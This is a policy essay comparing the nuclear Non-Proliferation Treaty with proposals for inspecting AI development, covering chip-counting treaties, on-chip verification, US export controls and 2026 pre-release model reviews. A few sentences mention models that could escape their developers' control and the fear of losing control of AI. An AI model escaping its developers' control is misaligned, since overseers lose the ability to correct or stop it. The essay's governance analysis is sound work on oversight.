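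He expects China to stay outside, at least at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. He also concedes that critics might fault the agreement, as they have the NPT, for allowing some states a dangerous capability and denying it to others. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips, could resent this.

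### A treaty that inspects the leaders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, wants inspection to begin with the leading states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A treaty text on the website of a related book, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, supplies many of the details:

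- **Who is inspected:** every party, including the United States and China.
- **What inspectors check:** where the AI chips are and what they are doing. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level in Belfield's plan, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Parties must put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a chip made by Nvidia) in a declared building, where inspectors can use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work. They must also restrict some AI research.
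- **What a party receives:** assurance that its rivals have stopped too, continued use of existing AI, and AI chips, whose sale between parties the new agency would normally approve.
- **What happens to a state that refuses:** the agency would normally forbid chip sales to it. It may face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on its data centres if it is trying to build superintelligence.

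The 16-chip limit fits the ban on large training runs quite well. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them, at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, would take about two years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and probably longer in practice. But they could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. A company could therefore use unmonitored chips for a run that needs approval, and the agency would have to learn of it in some other way.

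Inspection under this draft would be faster and more intrusive than under the NPT. Parties would have 120 days to register their large groups of chips, whereas the NPT gave its original parties two years to bring a safeguards agreement into force. If the agency's council suspected a secret site, a majority could order an inspection, and the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, the members of the inspection team would need the state's approval.

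The two texts differ on who would be in charge. Scher and colleagues start with a council of the United States and China, which could add other members. The website's draft has a council of 15, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They expect other countries to join mainly because those governments come to share the fear of extinction, with access to AI infrastructure as an added incentive.

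### Robinson's "Grand Bargain"

Mark Robinson, an adviser on science diplomacy at Oxford, also wants to start with the two leading powers. RegulatingAI's *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, describes a first agreement between the United States and China on the use of AI in nuclear command systems, possibly by 2028. A UN-backed agency would follow, perhaps starting with only about 70 staff. Robinson wants it to balance the interests of the leading AI powers, middle-ranking countries and poorer ones, as Atoms for Peace did for nuclear "haves" and "have-nots".

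*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Robinson calls this a new "Grand Bargain", and gives 2028 as the date for the agency itself. Neither account specifies what inspectors would check, what the "have-nots" would receive or what would happen to a state that refused. As they describe it, the plan mostly sets out the order in which governments should negotiate. Atoms for Peace is also an awkward model for strict inspection, because it spread reactors and enriched uranium years before the IAEA could inspect them.

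### Proposals from outside the leading states

Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District but does not present his plan as Brazilian policy. He starts from the uneven spread of computing power. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%, while only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer AI chips. Many other countries depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes fears that restricting these models would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services.

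Gomes would have manufacturers build inspection into the chips. A chip would produce a signed record of any large training run, wherever it took place, so the system would cover users in leading and poorer states alike. Poorer countries would get subsidised chips for public services such as health and education. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would do the checking, so that rich countries did not control it. Penalties for a user that broke the rules would escalate from having to correct the problem, to losing its certification, to losing access to the shared computing power. Gomes says less about a state that never joined, though it would presumably miss the subsidies.

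Some of the proposed chips would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital licence, whereas an IAEA inspector can report a reactor but can't switch it off. Gomes cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that even allies of the United States might not buy chips with a remote off-switch. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to authorise any shutdown. That would help, but a buyer would still depend on others' consent to keep using the chips it already had, as well as to buy more.

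France's national AI commission recommended a looser combination of standards and aid before the AI summit the country hosted in 2025. It proposed a fund for computing infrastructure in developing countries and a World AI Organisation to set binding standards. Belfield, who describes these recommendations, does not say that a country would have to meet the standards to get the money.

In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall, who work at universities in Singapore and Britain, called for an international agency to keep a few companies or powerful states from deciding the future of AI alone (*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*).

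Middle-ranking countries could also try to avoid depending on the leading ones. *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, from Oxford's politics department, describes a plan for such countries to develop advanced AI together. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands similarly agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together instead of relying on American plants. If the AI plan worked, its members could ask for better terms in any later bargain over access.

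### Which inspection tools carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and discusses three in detail.

The agency's database of public information is the easiest measure to copy. It collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, since AI companies already publish some information about their models. Itemised inventories are the hardest to copy. A data centre could list its chips, memory and networking equipment much as a nuclear plant lists its uranium, but only a central body with legal powers could require it to.

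The easiest tools to adopt are those that need no bargain. The inventory is closest to what Article III requires, and it is the one for which a state would expect something in return. Krawec describes the IAEA's technical cooperation programme as access to technology for states that comply with safeguards, and suggests studying it as a model for such an exchange. The programme may be a weak model because it also helps countries outside the NPT.

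*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, grew out of a research event in April 2026. It examines 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. International inspectors were far more common in treaties with more parties, and they used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

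Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that remote monitoring would suit AI, citing the IAEA's cameras, seals and automatic data links, and the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear tests. Under their proposal, continuous monitoring of chip exports, electricity use and cloud computing would come first, with visits to data centres as a backstop. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a special inspection, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a state that has a powerful ally. These examples are better evidence that states would tolerate remote monitoring than that it would detect cheating, because they show what governments agreed to and not how well it worked.

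They would give the job to a new body rather than the IAEA, and model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has more experience working with industry. The new body would have trouble hiring, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Its inspectors would also have to judge whether a model was dangerous, whereas a nuclear inspector mostly checks whether material is where it should be.

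### How the terms compare with Articles III and IV

Klein and Patrick's version is the closest to the NPT, because the countries receiving help accept conditions and the leading states do not. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is also close in practice, since the penalty would fall on importers. But he describes Article III as barring nuclear exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards, when it requires safeguards only on what the supplier sells. His agreement would make every sale depend on compliance across the buyer's whole AI industry, which is more like Canada's refusal to sell South Korea a reactor until it ratified the NPT.

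Article IV gave the non-nuclear states less help than these proposals offer but more independence. The right it recognised did not depend on a supplier's approval, and West Germany relied on it to enrich uranium. The AI proposals offer more definite benefits, such as chips or subsidies, but the supplier can take them away. The superintelligence draft would also restrict research on better AI chips. Even countries that joined the treaty could buy chipmaking machines only after the agency had assessed the risk that they would divert the machines or leave the treaty. A country that disliked its suppliers' terms would therefore find it hard to respond by making its own chips, as West Germany did by enriching uranium.

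The NPT is a poor precedent for inspecting the United States and China, because the nuclear-weapon states never accepted compulsory inspection under it. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side admitted inspectors in return for the right to inspect the other, rather than for technology. That right is also the main thing Scher and colleagues offer Washington and Beijing. They offer other countries terms more like the NPT's, with access as the reward for joining, although American and Chinese companies would be inspected too.

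## Do the states where AI is developed face a comparable bargain?

The United States and China, which lead in AI, do not face a comparable bargain. Their position resembles that of the nuclear-weapon states in 1968, which never accepted compulsory inspection. Countries that import American AI chips face something closer to it, because the United States attaches security conditions to the sales. But the conditions in force in late 2026 mainly keep computing power from Chinese companies, and they give no international body a right to inspect the AI that the importing country develops.

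### Inspecting the leaders

The main argument for exempting the nuclear powers, that they had nothing to divert, does not apply to AI. Inspectors would presumably look for models that can help hackers or terrorists, or that escape their developers' control, and such models appear first at the most advanced companies. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American, have a clear lead, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Exempting the United States and China would therefore leave the most advanced companies uninspected.

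Access to chips would not tempt the United States, but it might tempt China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limit China's share of a product to half of what American users receive, and require the buyer to screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. China therefore already gets some chips on conditions, but these two protect American supply and control who uses the chips without addressing how safely Chinese developers train their models.

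The United States could in principle ask for inspection in return for more chips, but China would have reason to see this as a trap. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues examine the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that a rival will not find a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. The United States leads in computing power, so China could easily make the same objection to a freeze at present levels.

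Inspection could also hurt AI companies more than it hurt West German firms. An inspector at a fuel plant might learn how efficient the process was, but a rival would still have to build its own plant. An AI company's main product is a file of numbers called model weights, which are set during training. Anyone who copies the file has the finished model without paying to train it, and the training records could help a rival build the next one. Hatz also describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing information about the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. By that standard, Chinese inspections of an American AI laboratory, or American inspections of a Chinese one, would be among the hardest cases.

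From 1966 to 1968 Washington and Moscow both wanted inspectors in third countries, above all West Germany. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a mutual interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

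No third country's AI seems to worry Washington and Beijing the way West Germany's nuclear industry worried Moscow. The two governments might come to share a fear of terrorists with dangerous models, or of losing control of AI altogether, and the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on the second fear. But American export policy in 2026 treats China as the main danger, and the two countries compete for customers. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) warned in June that American limits on releasing models risked handing foreign sales to Chinese rivals. This looks more like the rivalry among nuclear suppliers in the 1950s than the American-Soviet cooperation on the treaty in 1967.

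### What inspectors could count

Nuclear accounting works because material can only be in one place. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a store, the store is a kilogram short, and an inspector who can measure accurately enough will notice. Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, so no inventory can reveal that a copy has gone to another country. Publishing the weights is even harder to undo, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

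Most proposals therefore rely on counting chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of power. Exporters can withhold advanced chips. The number of operations in a training run is also a rough measure of how capable the model will be.

A chip, like plutonium, can only be in one place, but its user can be anywhere. An inspector who finds every chip at its registered location still does not know who is renting the chips or what they are being used for. The same chips could be training a model, running one for customers or simulating the weather.

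Ansari assesses 20 ways of dealing with this problem. A few work already. Cloud companies' billing records show what kind of chips a customer used and for how long. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and similar signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But these results came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against someone who disguises the work. That case matters most to an inspector, because a state that intended to cheat would disguise it.

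The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include meters inside the chip that count its operations, and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based controls would take the leading manufacturers between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If development began in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the controls would be widespread enough in late 2031 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2034. The plan is feasible because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, which may no longer be true by then.

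Ansari thinks it would be enough for these meters to show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, even if they could be defeated. This is a sensible standard, but a seal is only useful if someone is allowed in to inspect it.

The NPT went ahead without such instruments because the IAEA sent people instead. Governments could also send inspectors to data centres, but the problem of secrets would then be at its worst, because people who can check what a training run is doing can also learn from it. Even domestic rules now rest largely on trust. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the training figures that companies report.

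### What American chip exports require

The closest thing to Articles III and IV in American law was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says the rule aimed to give the most advanced American models, and the large groups of chips needed to train them, to countries and companies "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into several tiers.

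The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies. It formally repealed most of the rule, including a control on exporting model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal was part of a new rule, mainly about China, that took effect the same day.

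The United States already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company based in China, wherever the company wanted to use them. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed this requirement, which Hogan Lovells, another law firm, traces to 2023. A Chinese company could get around it by renting chips in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

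The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at full speed, they would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Training a leading model in one foreign data centre under the threshold would therefore be slow. The rule adds several data centres together only if their operators have linked them.

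The rule also restored licence requirements for chip sales to many countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sold there would be diverted to Chinese users. Sales in these five countries need no licence if the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report them. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while a qualifying American competitor in Malaysia does not. West Germany and Japan objected to a similar disadvantage in 1967.

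So American exports trade access for security conditions, but on different terms from the NPT's. The importing country's companies must keep out certain customers, and sellers and data centres must know whom they serve. The checks depend mostly on what these companies know and report. Atoms for Peace was much more intrusive, since a buyer had to admit American inspectors to any place at any time. Buyers today also get less assurance in return. Article IV recognised a right that no supplier could withdraw, and Japan had a written promise of treatment as good as Euratom's. The United States, by contrast, wrote, abandoned and replaced its worldwide chip rules in less than two years without anyone else's consent.

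The United States may not be asking for much in return for its AI either. Its AI Exports Program promotes sales of American AI abroad. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that companies would make anyway. If the paper is right about those deals, the United States is giving up a chance to get something in exchange.

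Models are easier to obtain than chips, because anyone can download an open-weight one without a treaty or a licence. But the most capable American models run on their developers' servers, so foreign users can lose access quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress says this removed them from public access, while the Brennan Center (2026) calls it a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Both may be right, since a company that cannot check every user's nationality has to block everyone in order to block foreigners. The models returned on 1 July.

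A power station cut off from new fuel can run for months on the fuel already in its reactor, but a country using a model on someone else's server can lose access at once. This gives model suppliers more immediate leverage than uranium suppliers had. It also gives other countries a good reason to prefer models they can download, even less capable ones, and each country that chooses them weakens the suppliers' leverage.

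### Does anyone admit foreign inspectors?

None of the main arrangements of 2026 obliges a state or an AI company to admit foreign inspectors. The American government has begun to examine models before their release, but for its own purposes. The White House's *Executive Order 14409*, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers can volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government can take up to 30 days to review a model, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

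In practice developers may have little choice. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a wide release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of President Trump, concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only". This seems fair, although OpenAI's reasons for complying are harder to document.

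The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The NPT's inspection rules also require a state to run its own checks, but the IAEA then verifies them. The American framework has no comparable outside verification and could obstruct it.

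The outside auditors that American companies have promised will not inspect on behalf of other governments. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. These steps carry out an accord the companies signed with Trump in September, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. An auditor could be a foreign firm, but it would still work for the company.

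Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, including American ones, comes closest to a foreign inspector. Ansari notes that developers agree to the tests and that no law requires them to. The arrangement resembles the nuclear powers' voluntary offers, except that a company makes the offer instead of a government. The company can presumably withdraw the offer, and Washington might be able to forbid it.

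The Paris Call, a declaration from a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November, would encourage more testing of this kind. In the text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers undertake to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators" where appropriate and proportionate to the risk. National authorities would still oversee safety standards, and a company could comply without admitting a foreign evaluator.

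Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to Stanciuc, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies that signed. The Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its list is probably the better guide to which states signed, because the Netherlands is itself a signatory.

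At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such a framework could lead to international inspection, but nobody has yet agreed to it.

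Participants in the Barbados summit also asked governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. This request was much like the Latin American countries' 1968 proposal for a fund of fissionable material.

In the 1960s the two leading powers wanted inspection and other states resisted it. In these appeals over AI, the pressure comes from the other states. In September 2026 leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*), and the Paris Call and the Barbados summit followed. Most of these countries have no leading AI company, and they have little leverage. The Euratom states and Japan could delay a treaty that both superpowers wanted, but the United States and China are not asking anyone to ratify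 an AI treaty.

### The case against the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium met this condition. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they are reportedly being smuggled to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones. Better algorithms also let a country do more with the chips it already has.

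This objection weakens the case for the bargain more than the case for inspection. Article III covers nuclear material no matter who made it, and West Germany enriched its own uranium under safeguards, so inspection depends more on being able to count the material than on the material being scarce. But Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 because suppliers controlled fuel and reactors. If good chips become easy to get, inspectors could still count them in countries that allow inspection, but suppliers would have lost their means of persuading other countries to allow it. Ansari thinks chips can support inspection but that the opportunity is shrinking.

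Horowitz and Kahn also stress that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. An agency that tried to inspect all AI would have to enter banks, hospitals and schools. The usual reply is that inspectors need to inspect only the largest training runs, which would leave nearly all users alone. This works as long as the danger stays with the largest models. Horowitz and Kahn suspect that it will not, because open models slightly behind the leading ones may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes.

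Their last objection is that inspectors of AI would have no obvious counterpart to the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as significant. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, but AI becomes more useful by degrees. The thresholds in AI rules are indeed somewhat arbitrary, and they quickly become outdated. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Some researchers already want the European Union to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶.

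Horowitz and Kahn, writing in June 2025, allow that superintelligence might create a sharper line, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. A year later the American government was restricting particular models, apparently because of their hacking abilities, so officials can draw a line when they feel they have to. But they drew it one model at a time and in private. A treaty would need a test that other governments could see and apply, and the test that the June order calls for is classified.

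Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that nuclear history can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI is not much like nuclear technology. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a good reason to study the history, but Hatz concedes much of what Horowitz and Kahn say about copying the institutions.

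They would prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). That would suit AI's many ordinary uses better than an agency modelled on the IAEA. It would still raise the question of inspection, because ICAO's auditors visit all its member states, including the leading aviation powers, to check how they oversee safety.
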